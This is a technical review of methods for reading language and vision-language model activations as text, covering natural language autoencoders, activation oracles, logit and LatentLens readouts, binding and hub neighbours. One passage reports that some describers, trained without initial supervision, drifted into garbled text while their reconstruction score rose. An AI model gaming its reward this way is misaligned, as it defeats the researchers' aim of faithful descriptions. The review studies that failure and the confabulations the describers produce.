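Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by training two copies of the language model together. The describer, which they call the activation verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and has to produce the original hidden state. It consists of the model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map and a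 constant. Both copies are trained to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the hidden state, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and R(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely.

The researchers report the result as the share of variance recovered:

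share = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average state).

For three Claude models, each examined at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, this share reached 0.6 to 0.8. A share of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be if one ignored the description and always guessed the average.

Some of the missing 20 to 40% may be due to a weak describer or reconstructor, or to the limit of about 500 tokens per description, so it can't all be assumed to be the part of the state that has no words. The measure also weights differences between states by their size, whether or not the model uses them, so a description that scores 0.8 could still omit a small difference that decides where a robot's hand goes.

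The loss doesn't require the description to be in English, or even to make sense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each state. This training alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then kept the describer close to the style of the summaries. In early experiments without this initial training, some describers began to produce garbled text while the reconstruction score went up.

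Paraphrasing the final describers' descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling the snippets lowered the score only slightly. The describers therefore do not seem to rely on a hidden code, and the reconstructor must get most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions can still be false.

### How a false sentence can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026) give an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Suppose a description includes two claims: that a hidden state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of the space, in which case the second claim could be true, false or absent without much effect on the score. Training rewards a description for picking out the state, whether or not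 it correctly explains what the state does.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the topic mattered more than unrelated false ones. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a specific chronicle that the text never refers to. That claim is false, but it earns some reward because it points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

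Descriptions can still capture something the model uses. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, and the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's own state. About half the time, the completed line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". In another case, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. The edit contained none of the numbers in the output, so it did more than make a particular word more likely.

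Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal link, but not that the state is a "belief" about rewards, since a representation of the instructions might respond in the same way. Their view seems right. The support for the rabbit description comes from changing the model and observing the outcome, and the reconstruction score could not have provided that support.

### How much is made up

Researchers call invented details in these descriptions confabulations. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example from the same couplet, where the description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic advises people to look for themes and not to rely on single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often correct than specific details, and that claims repeated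 at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. These figures probably overstate the errors about the hidden state itself, because the state can contain a forecast or inference that isn't in the text. Many of the claims are still plainly wrong. One text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", the second of which has the same ending as the real surname.

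Given only one of these same descriptions, another model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore be very informative as a whole even when most of its individual claims are unsupported.

It isn't clear that better reconstruction makes the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved. They point to a gap in the reward, which depends only on the average of the states that fit a description. Suppose a state is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Learning that it points either east or west rules out half the options, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so this true and useful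 information adds nothing to the reward. In their alternative, the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the state. This rewards such information, and it slowed the growth of confabulation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded claims that a judge could verify against the text. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague. They also found that long training can make a describer less useful even as reconstruction improves. Mentions of plausible methods for solving a maths problem, for instance, became less common after an early peak.

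Their work also contains some evidence that describers do more than repeat the input. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of a few of its hidden states than with the text itself. The describer may have done some of the inferring, but it brought out something the model did not report when asked directly.

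### Asking questions about a state

An activation oracle answers questions about hidden states instead of describing them unprompted, so a researcher can ask about one property directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to do this on several kinds of task with known answers, such as yes-or-no questions and predicting the text around a state. The answer can also be a phrase, so "prompt injection" would no longer have to appear as two separate words. A related method, the Oracle Lens, can also answer in phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* compares it with lenses built for concepts of several tokens.

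An oracle can also guess from the question. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points, and the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may simply rebuild the surrounding text and answer from that, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so when an oracle doesn't report something, the information may still be in the hidden states.

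### Images, sound and robots

Almost all of this work describes hidden states that came from text. The closest counterpart for images is *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which trains an oracle on a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture. The oracle receives the states of all the patches while the picture is still forming. Some questions concern the user's prompt, such as what a person is repairing. Others concern details that the prompt left open and the generator filled in. These are the better test because the oracle can't answer them just by reconstructing the prompt, although it could still give a typical answer. But these questions too have answers in words, and the states come from a generator, not from a language model processing a photograph.

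*Through the LENS* (2026) also produces sentences about the hidden states of vision-language models. It sorts the hidden states into groups and shows another model the image patches that belong most strongly to each group. That model describes the patches without receiving the hidden states. If all the patches happen to show grass, "grass" will look like a good label even if the group encodes a texture or a position in the frame.

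In *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), a small language model turns a robot's plan, made of six hidden vectors, into text. The developers train this small model, freeze it, and then use its output to train the planner. The plan is readable partly because the planner was trained to make it so, and its readability therefore reveals little about the states of an ordinary vision-language-action model. *Act with Intent* (2026) freezes a trained robot model and fits separate decoders to its states. It finds that the component the developers built to hold the robot's intent encodes the purpose of a task most compactly.

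No one seems to have published a comparable describer for the hidden states of speech or audio models, or a natural language autoencoder for image patches. The existing autoencoders start from written summaries of the text before each state, so an image version would need a substitute. For the patch on the dog's flank, the obvious substitute would be a caption, but captions rarely include details such as the dog being 3.2 metres away.

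## What a list of nearest words leaves out and what it gets wrong

A list of nearest words won't give the dog's exact distance either, because it keeps only the highest-scoring words. The model's scores for all its words, called logits, usually do contain the distance when taken together. If the unembedding matrix has full rank, meaning that its word vectors span the whole space, the complete list of logits determines the normalised hidden state exactly.

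### The complete list determines the state

With full rank, two different normalised states can never give the same logits, so anyone who has all the logits can solve for the state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that probabilities are enough too. The softmax shifts all the log-probabilities by the same constant, which cancels when one subtracts one word's from another's:

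log p(word) − log p(reference word) = (w_word − w_reference) · h,

where h is the normalised state and each w is a word's vector in the unembedding matrix. A state of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 independent equations of this kind, and Llama 2's 32,000 tokens normally supply them. The theorem is about the final hidden state, but the logit lens applies the same matrix to earlier states, so the argument carries over. For the J-lens, the matrix J has to be invertible as well.

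An invented model with three words and three-number states shows where the distance goes. Leave out normalisation for now, and let the word directions be

dog = (2, 0, 0.1), cat = (0, 2, 0.1), car = (−1, −1, −0.2).

The third coordinate stands for distance. One dog has the state (3, 1, 0) and another, further away, has (3, 1, 5).

| State | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "car" | Probability of "dog" |
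|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 6 | 2 | −4 | 98.2% |
| (3, 1, 5) | 6.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 98.2% |

Anyone reading the top word would say that the two states are the same. But the matrix of word directions has a determinant of −0.4, and a matrix with a non-zero determinant is invertible. In this case

distance = −5 × (dog + cat + 2 × car),

which gives 0 for the first state and 5 for the second. Among the probabilities, the difference shows up mostly in "car", which drops from about 45 in a million to 10 in a million. Few people would look there. (The three probabilities alone would not be enough in this tiny model, because they sum to 1 and so contain only two independent numbers.)

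None of this makes a word list easier to read. To recover a distance from 32,000 scores, someone has to fit a formula to labelled examples, which amounts to training a probe.

### Truncation and scale

Truncating the list to the top five or ten words loses information because many different states share the same top words. The lost information is often about an object's properties. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) points out that lenses applied to visual tokens mostly return the object's name. It instead proposes asking the model a question, such as which word best describes the object's colour, and using a Jacobian to approximate how the answer depends on the visual tokens. In a test with 27 colours, none of them used to build the approximation, the embedding lens found the right colour 25.5% of the time and the new method 51.2%, while the model's own answers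 were right 72.1% of the time. Much of the colour information missing from the lens's output was therefore present in the visual tokens.

Directions in a model's final hidden states that barely affect the scores (logits) can still matter for its predictions. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least in ten language models and replaced each final hidden state's component along them with its average. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the prediction several times as much. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, the choice between "cup" and "glass" depends on a small difference between two high scores, and the weak directions contribute a large share of such differences. The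 effect was small in the median document, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess harm to the predictions.

Normalisation also discards the length of a hidden state, because it divides the state by its overall size before scoring, so a state and its double get the same list. Cosine similarity, which the embedding lens and LatentLens use, has the same effect. If a model encoded the strength of something in the length of its hidden state, none of these readouts would show it, though a researcher could report the length next to the words.

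Normalisation can also make one kind of information look like another. If the invented model divides each state by its root mean square, as Llama and Qwen models do, the probability of "dog" is 90% for the near dog and 74% for the distant one. The distant dog's larger third coordinate raises the root mean square, so the division shrinks the other two coordinates more. A reader would probably interpret the lower probability as uncertainty about the dog, although only the distance has changed.

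### Degree

A list of nearest words loses degree, the exact value of a quantity, when one word covers a whole range. As de Senneville's team notes, no two pictures of bananas show exactly the same yellow, but the word "yellow" has one fixed vector. The score for "yellow" could still vary with the shade, but a ranked list hides most of that variation.

Information can still be lost when a model answers in numbers. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, gave vision-language models dashcam images and asked how fast the car carrying the camera was going. The models' answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h on average, while linear probes on their hidden states were off by 4.7 to 5.8 km/h. The hidden states encoded the speed of other vehicles only weakly, so no readout could have recovered it well.

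Fine-tuning on the task can repair some of this loss. It raised Qwen3-VL's score for classifying the car's own speed as "stopped", "slow" or "moderate" from 40.9 to 90.1 out of 100. But these classes are coarse, since "moderate" covers every speed above 18 km/h.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the robot model MolmoBot encodes the robot's distance to a target along separate directions for coarse and fine scales. The paper's explanation is that the robot has to tolerate noise during the approach but get the grasp right to within a centimetre. A word such as "near" would at best match the coarse direction.

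Other content, such as "prompt injection", has no single-token name. Some abstract concepts may also spread so thinly over many tokens that none of them ranks high.

### Which property belongs to which object

The list "red, blue, square, circle" fits a picture of a red square and a blue circle just as well as it fits a picture of a blue square and a red circle. It leaves out what researchers call binding, the information about which properties belong together.

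Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give it an exact definition. A scene's feature code F records which features occur anywhere in the scene. Its object code O records which combinations of features occur as objects. The two pictures above have the same F but different O. For a representation Z of the scene,

binding information = I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code and H(O | Z) is what remains of it once Z is known. A word list is, at best, an estimate of F.

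The researchers measured binding in DINOv2, an image encoder, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes. The object code of such a picture takes 39.9 bits to specify. A probe recovered 92.2% of this information from all the patch vectors, while the best probe recovered 48.5% from the single vector the encoder uses to summarise the whole image.

A linear probe on that summary vector did much worse. It recovered 5.7 bits, of which only 0.3 went beyond what the features alone would reveal. Apart from normalisation, the logit lens and the J-lens also score each word with a linear function of the state, so a single state may contain binding information that their scores can't show. The experiment was on an image encoder, though, and the same percentages may not hold inside a language model.

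With images, a reader can partly work out which properties belong to the same object by checking which patches give "red" and which give "square". This helps less when objects overlap or when attention has mixed information between patches. A list from a single state offers no such clue. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that a J-lens list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected.

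There may be no word for the mechanism behind binding. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, find that vision-language models keep objects apart using spatial indices that don't depend on what the objects are. The same index works equally well for a square and a spider, so no word obviously describes it. A good test of any readout is to give the model two scenes that differ only in which features belong to which objects, and check whether the readout differs.

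### There is always a nearest word

The losses above make a list incomplete, but a list can also be wrong. The simplest reason is that these methods return a word even when none fits. In the invented model, the state (0, 0, −5) contains only a distance. Its logits are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, so the readout is "car" with a probability of 69%.

Ignoring words with low scores may not catch such cases, because Krojer and colleagues found that a higher logit doesn't necessarily come with a better description. Their own method has a related weakness, since a few "hub" states can be the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens whatever the image shows.

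To control for this error, a researcher can run the same readout on random vectors, which have no content, and count how often a judge accepts the resulting words. The random vectors should have the same average and spread in each coordinate as real hidden states. Otherwise, the readout might fail on them just because they are unusual. If the judge accepts words for 20% of the random vectors, a 25% success rate on real patches is weak evidence that the readout works.

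### The next word mistaken for a description

A readout may also return a word that depends on the right content but doesn't describe it. Krojer and colleagues gave a model an image of written text. On a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which are sensible continuations of "couch" but don't describe what is in the patch.

The same thing happens with sound. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies the logit lens to a speech model while it listens to a user. At the word "pros", the intermediate layers gave "and". At "and", they gave "con" and "cons". The model was predicting the next word, so someone who read these lists as a transcript would wrongly conclude that it had misheard.

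Zou and Marttinen show that an upcoming answer can largely displace a description of the scene. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last position before the model answers which of two objects is closer. In rendered scenes, these probes did little better than chance at identifying the closer object. Other probes on the same states could identify the letter of the correct answer option, with accuracy peaking at 91.3% for Qwen3-VL. A word readout at this position would be more likely to show "A" or "B" than anything about depth.

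Random states would not expose this error, because "potato" does depend on the couch. Researchers need cases where the present content and the likely next word differ, and need to score the list against each separately.

### Frequent words

Words such as "the" and "and" often rank high for reasons that have little to do with the state. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's readouts in early layers, and tests whether the lens causes this. Averaged over many inputs, the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about the same probability as the model's final output did. The logit lens gave them far too little in early layers. The paper concludes that the tuned lens does not add a bias towards frequent tokens.

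That conclusion is right about the average, but the test is easy to pass. A lens that always returned the model's average output, whatever the hidden state, would also pass, and its top words would always be common ones. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a particular state encodes "the".

De Senneville's team had a similar problem with colours. In their approximation, the part that was the same for every image made "gray" about 49 times as likely as "silver", and the part that depended on the image was too weak to offset this. Removing the constant part created new problems, such as "taxi" instead of "yellow", or correct answers in Chinese. The team settled on using the constant part as a filter to select the 200 words that best suit the question, or 5,000 when the question is about an object's name. The image alone then decides the order of those words. This works fairly well,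 but the words a reader sees can depend heavily on such choices.

Researchers can use frequency-matched words to check whether frequency explains a result. If "grass" ranks high on a patch of lawn because of what the patch shows, it should also rank above unrelated words that are equally common. In Xu's study, the model's two leading candidates differed along the weak directions far more than two words picked at random from the vocabulary. But pairs of equally frequent words showed most of the same effect, so only a smaller part was specific to the context.

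### Language bias in visual tokens

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that the bias towards common words is in the visual tokens themselves. They describe "over-alignment", in which vision-language models push visual tokens too close to text and statistical patterns of language then obscure details of the image.

To locate the bias, they took captions from the training data and calculated the principal components of the captions' token vectors. These are the directions along which the vectors vary most. The top few were nearly the same for every text dataset they tried. The researchers then measured how much of a visual token lies in the space that the components span:

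alignment = ‖part of (v − m) inside the text space‖ / ‖v − m‖,

where v is the visual token and m is the average text vector. Alignment was high in the early and middle layers, and it fell sharply when they left out the top components. They concluded that the bias sits mainly in those few directions, and they corrected each visual token by removing them:

corrected v = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the top text components. This requires no training. The table shows results before and after the correction.

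| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about whether an object is present (POPE score) | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| Captions that mention an absent object (CHAIR, %) | 35.2 → 29.8 | 52.8 → 45.6 |
| Absent objects among all objects mentioned (CHAIR, %) | 10.4 → 8.2 | 15.8 → 13.0 |
| Responses with invented content (AMBER, %) | 28.6 → 25.1 | 38.8 → 29.9 |
| Objects in the image that the captions mention (recall, %) | 67.1 → 67.5 | 77.9 → 75.1 |

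The models clearly invent fewer objects after the correction. For LLaVA, part of the gain may come from saying less, since its captions also leave out more objects that are in the image. Saying less can't explain the result for Qwen, whose recall rose slightly. The researchers also fine-tuned both models' connectors on the same data, with and without the correction, and the corrected versions wrote better captions on both datasets.

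The evidence about the words is much thinner. Saini's team applied the logit lens to 11 patches from four images, at layers 26 to 28. Before the correction, the top words included "a", "in", "by" and "and". Afterwards they included "bench", "doorway", "man" and "refrigerator", but nobody scored whether these new words were true of their patches. If the top text components favour function words, as the researchers think, removing them will push content words up the list whether or not those words fit. The old words may not have been errors about the image either, since in layers this late "a" could be the model's prediction of the next word.

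The new words have some indirect support. When the researchers trained linear probes to detect 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens, the probes did better after the correction at every depth. But removing directions from a vector can't add information to it, so the result means that the objects became easier for this kind of probe to find, not that the logit lens names them correctly.

So the study shows that the corrected words are more plausible, but not that they are more accurate. One missing control is removing other directions that account for as much of the variation in the visual tokens. Random directions would be too weak a comparison, because removing them would take away almost none of that variation.

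Shuffling the images would test the words more directly. A judge would score how well the words from each patch fit that patch, and then how well they fit a patch from another image. "Refrigerator" should fit a kitchen much better than a street, but it is also a good guess for almost any patch of any kitchen, so the other images should include similar scenes. If the words fit a patch from a different kitchen just as well, they reflect what kitchens usually contain and give little information about the patch itself.

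## Image patches read as words

Published estimates of how often a readout finds a fitting word for an image patch range from 2% to 86%. They vary partly because readouts have improved a lot since 2024, and partly because models differ and studies use very different standards for what counts as a fitting word.

### The logit lens on patches

Reading a picture patch by patch only makes sense if a model keeps information about an object near the object's place in the picture. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which turns each picture into 576 visual tokens. They chose photographs with a small object that the model could identify, and replaced some of the tokens with an average token. Replacing the tokens on and right next to the object, about 33 of them, made the model drop the object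 from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing 40 random tokens made the model drop it from only 2%.

Neo's team then applied the logit lens. In late layers, it often decoded image patches into words for what they showed, such as "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross" for patches of a patterned sweater. This surprised the researchers, because nobody had trained the model to predict words at image positions.

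Such patches were still a minority. In 170 photographs with a large object, the word for the object's class ranked first on an average of 23.7% of the object's patches at the best layer for each image. In Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 COCO photographs, only 6.5% of visual tokens gave the correct class word at the best layer. Picking the best layer separately for each image overstates the lens's accuracy, since a reader who doesn't know the right answer can't do that. But the scoring was strict in one way, because it counted "diam" on a sweater as a miss.

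### Comparing patches with words in sentences

Figures like these suggested that most visual tokens can't be put into words. Krojer and colleagues suspected that the problem was the logit lens, because it compares states from every layer with the same output vectors, which suit only the late layers. Their method, LatentLens, compares a visual token with hidden states that the same language model computes for words in sentences.

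LatentLens first runs 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of labelled image regions, through each language model. It stores the words' hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 states per vocabulary token at each layer. For each visual token, it then finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns them with the descriptions they came from. These matches can come from any stored layer, regardless of the visual token's layer. For a patch of a church tower, one match was the state of "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". Unlike a fixed vector for "clocks", that state also contains information about the tower.

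The researchers tested 15 vision-language models: the nine pairings for which they had trained only a connector, and six released models. GPT-5 judged the results. It was given the picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five matching words without their sentences. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word was related. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. The best result was 86%, for the released model Molmo-7B-D.

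To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of them. Two judges who guess will also agree fairly often, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-5 and the researchers agree with a kappa of 0.68, which people usually call "substantial" and which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. This shows that GPT-5 applies the researchers' standard much as they do, but not that the standard is a good one.

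Cho and Kim (2025) show in *Revisit What You See* that how often visual tokens read as object names depends on the set of candidate words. They applied the logit lens to the final states of 173,173 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The top word named an object in the picture for 2.03% of tokens. When they limited the candidates to 176 words for common objects, the share rose to 40.44%, although the hidden states were the same.

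| Study | Readout and model | What counts as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Logit lens, LLaVA-1.5-7B | The object's class word ranks first on its patch | 23.7% |
| Neo and colleagues | Logit lens, Qwen2-VL-2B | The correct class word ranks first | 6.5% |
| Cho and Kim | Logit lens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | An object anywhere in the picture ranks first among all words | 2.0% |
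| Cho and Kim | Logit lens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | An object anywhere in the picture ranks first among 176 words | 40.4% |
| Krojer and colleagues | Logit lens, 15 models | One of five words relates to the patch or the picture | 24% |
| Krojer and colleagues | LatentLens, 15 models | One of five words relates to the patch or the picture | 68% |

The short candidate list excludes function words and word fragments, but it also makes lucky guesses easier. Its 176 words cover 62 kinds of object. If a picture contains three of these kinds, about eight of the words are correct, and a random guess succeeds 5% of the time. Always guessing a common object such as "person" would do better.

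Comparing 24% with 68% is fairer because the same judge applied the same standard to both lenses. The gap shows that the logit lens misses a lot, as the iLens results also suggest.

### Correcting the lens, or changing the model

The tuned lens seems an obvious way to fix the logit lens's trouble with early layers. Krojer and colleagues trained one on about 1.15 million visual tokens for each of four pairings. The table gives the percentage of interpretable tokens for each lens and the model's caption score out of 10.

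| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

The tuned lens helped slightly in one pairing and made the readouts worse in the other three. It probably made them worse because it is trained to match the model's final word probabilities, which don't have to describe anything at an image position. With OLMo-7B and CLIP, it improved the readouts in early layers but lost 31 to 44 percentage points in the last ones.

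One can also change the model to suit the lens. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, note that logit-lens maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They fine-tune models with an additional loss, which for a picture of a cat is

loss = average of −log p(cat) over patches with the cat + average of −log(1 − p(cat)) over all other patches,

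where p(cat) is the probability that the logit lens gives to "cat" at the last layer. The fine-tuned models produced sharper maps and did better on tests for invented objects, without getting worse at ordinary questions about pictures.

The maps may be poor simply because ordinary training doesn't push patches to resemble output words. The additional loss does, so a patch read as "cat" after fine-tuning is weak evidence about how an ordinary model represents cats. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki instead attribute the poor maps to image information moving out of the visual tokens and into the text. That is doubtful, because in these models the picture comes before the question, so its tokens can't take in anything from the question, and copying information to a later position doesn't erase the original.

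### Early visual tokens resemble mid-layer text

Because LatentLens stores text states from several layers, it can also show which layer's text a visual token most resembles. In the pairing of OLMo-7B and SigLIP, visual tokens at the model's input had most of their nearest neighbours in layer 8 rather than in the earliest layers. All six released models showed a similar jump, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap.

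The researchers' explanation is that visual tokens arrive with context from the vision encoder, while words gain theirs in the first layers. In the nine pairings, the cosine similarity between a word's state and its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. This would also explain why the embedding lens does poorly on patches, since it compares them with words that have no context yet.

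In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) also found that models did about as well on most standard tasks when the researchers skipped the attention and feed-forward updates of the visual tokens. For the few tasks that needed this processing, sending the visual tokens straight to the middle layers was enough.

The pattern may be weaker where developers have also trained the language model on pictures. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the similarity of visual tokens to their input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers, and at the input the visual tokens were closest to text vectors from layer 4.

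### Hub neighbours

LatentLens did much worse on some released models than on others. Its success rate averaged only 33 to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, and dropped sharply at some layers. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to hub neighbours, a few stored text states that match most visual tokens whatever the picture shows.

A small invented example shows how a hub can arise. Suppose two visual tokens have the states (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the store contains

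dog = (1, 1), lawn = (1, −1), hub = (4, 0).

The first visual token has a cosine similarity of 0.77 to "dog", 0.63 to "lawn" and 0.995 to the hub. The second is also most similar to the hub. Both visual tokens have a large first coordinate, which outweighs the difference between them. If we subtract the average visual token, (10, 0), from the visual tokens, and the average text state, (2, 0), from the text states, the visual tokens become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their nearest neighbours are then "dog" and "lawn" respectively.

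The researchers' correction, called z-scoring, also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates just because its values vary more:

corrected coordinate = (coordinate − average) / standard deviation.

They calculated the averages and standard deviations separately for visual tokens and text, using inputs other than the ones they tested. With this correction, about 50% to 80% of visual tokens were interpretable at each layer of the three worst-affected models, so the low scores had come from the readout rather than the models.

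Hubs could also contribute to the Mid-Layer Leap. If a model's hubs all came from one middle layer, visual tokens from every layer would appear to resemble that layer. The pairing of Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, where the nearest text came from layer 16 at every depth, looks a little like this. The researchers checked whether a few unusually large coordinates dominated the similarities and found no systematic evidence for it. But a hub can also come from an offset spread over many coordinates, so the layer comparison would be worth repeating with z-scored states.

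### What does "interpretable" prove?

A success rate of 68% sounds as if about two-thirds of the words were right, but one related word among five is enough. If each word had an independent 20% chance of being accepted, the success rate would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The five words are usually related in meaning, so the share of accepted words is probably higher than 20%. But many of the words could still be wrong without the headline figure showing it.

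The judge's instructions were also generous, allowing "abstract" words, such as an emotion or activity connected with the scene, and "global" words for things elsewhere in the picture. For example, "dog" counts for a box of grass if there is a dog on the other side of the photograph. About 70 to 75% of accepted words named something visible in the box, and the rest were split about equally between abstract and global words.

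Krojer and colleagues trained a connector for OLMo-7B and CLIP to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. The share of interpretable tokens fell to 38%, from 72% with the normal connector, and the accepted words were repeatedly the same few, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". So a readout can score 38% with words that would fit many photographs. A connector trained on only 800 examples scored 12%. The normal connector does much better than either, but some of its 72% may also come from such generic words.

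The stored captions shape the answers too. Nearly every stored state comes from a phrase about something visible, so even a poor match will sound like a description of a picture. Nouns make up 45 to 50% of the matches, which the researchers say may partly be because Visual Genome describes objects more than actions and relations. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the matching phrases and kept the versions most similar to the visual token, they found a closer match in 17 of 20 cases. For one token, "the sign reads dried beef king" became "the placard shows assorted meats".

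Even the random seed has some influence on the words. Two connectors that differed only in their seed shared half of their top five words on average, although the rest were similar in meaning.

The DINOv2 models show most clearly why readability is a poor measure of how well a model sees. With Llama 3 as the language model, more visual tokens were interpretable with DINOv2 than with SigLIP, yet the captions were far worse. Over all nine pairings, caption scores averaged 4.4 with DINOv2 and 6.8 with the other encoders. The words may have been too general. On pictures of written text, tokens from CLIP matched words in the picture, while tokens from DINOv2 gave generic words such as "screenshot". The judge could reasonably accept "screenshot", but a model needs more than that to report what the text says.

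None of this shows whether the model uses the content that the words describe, and Krojer and colleagues did not test that. The replacement experiment by Neo and colleagues shows that the model depends on the tokens covering an object, but not which of their content it uses, because replacing a token removes everything in it, including whatever no word describes.

### The modality gap

The "modality gap" is the tendency of image vectors and text vectors to occupy separate regions of a shared space. The gap is large in the nine pairings. The vectors for visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as those for text tokens, and the longest have larger values across all coordinates, not just a few extreme values. The directions differ too. In two pairings with CLIP, the distribution of similarities between visual tokens and their best matches in the store had two peaks at layer 16, at about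 0.15 to 0.2 and about 0.35 to 0.4.

Even a cosine of 0.4 is a loose match, because it means that only 16% (0.4 squared) of the visual token's squared length lies along the matching text state. A reader who sees only the matching phrase can't tell whether the other 84% is an offset that all visual tokens share, noise, or details of the picture that the caption doesn't mention.

Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower peak may come from background patches or others with little meaning. Fan and colleagues found a similar division at the input of models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B. About 60% of visual tokens carried information specific to the picture. The other 40% were nearly the same for every picture and could be removed without making the model worse. With the embedding lens, the nearest word to one group of these uninformative tokens was the fragment "igh", which describes nothing.

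LatentLens found 55 to 62% of visual tokens interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to the share that Fan and colleagues consider informative. This may be a coincidence, since nobody seems to have checked whether the two methods pick out the same tokens. If they do, the remaining tokens have no readable words because they contain nothing about the picture, and a better lens wouldn't find any.

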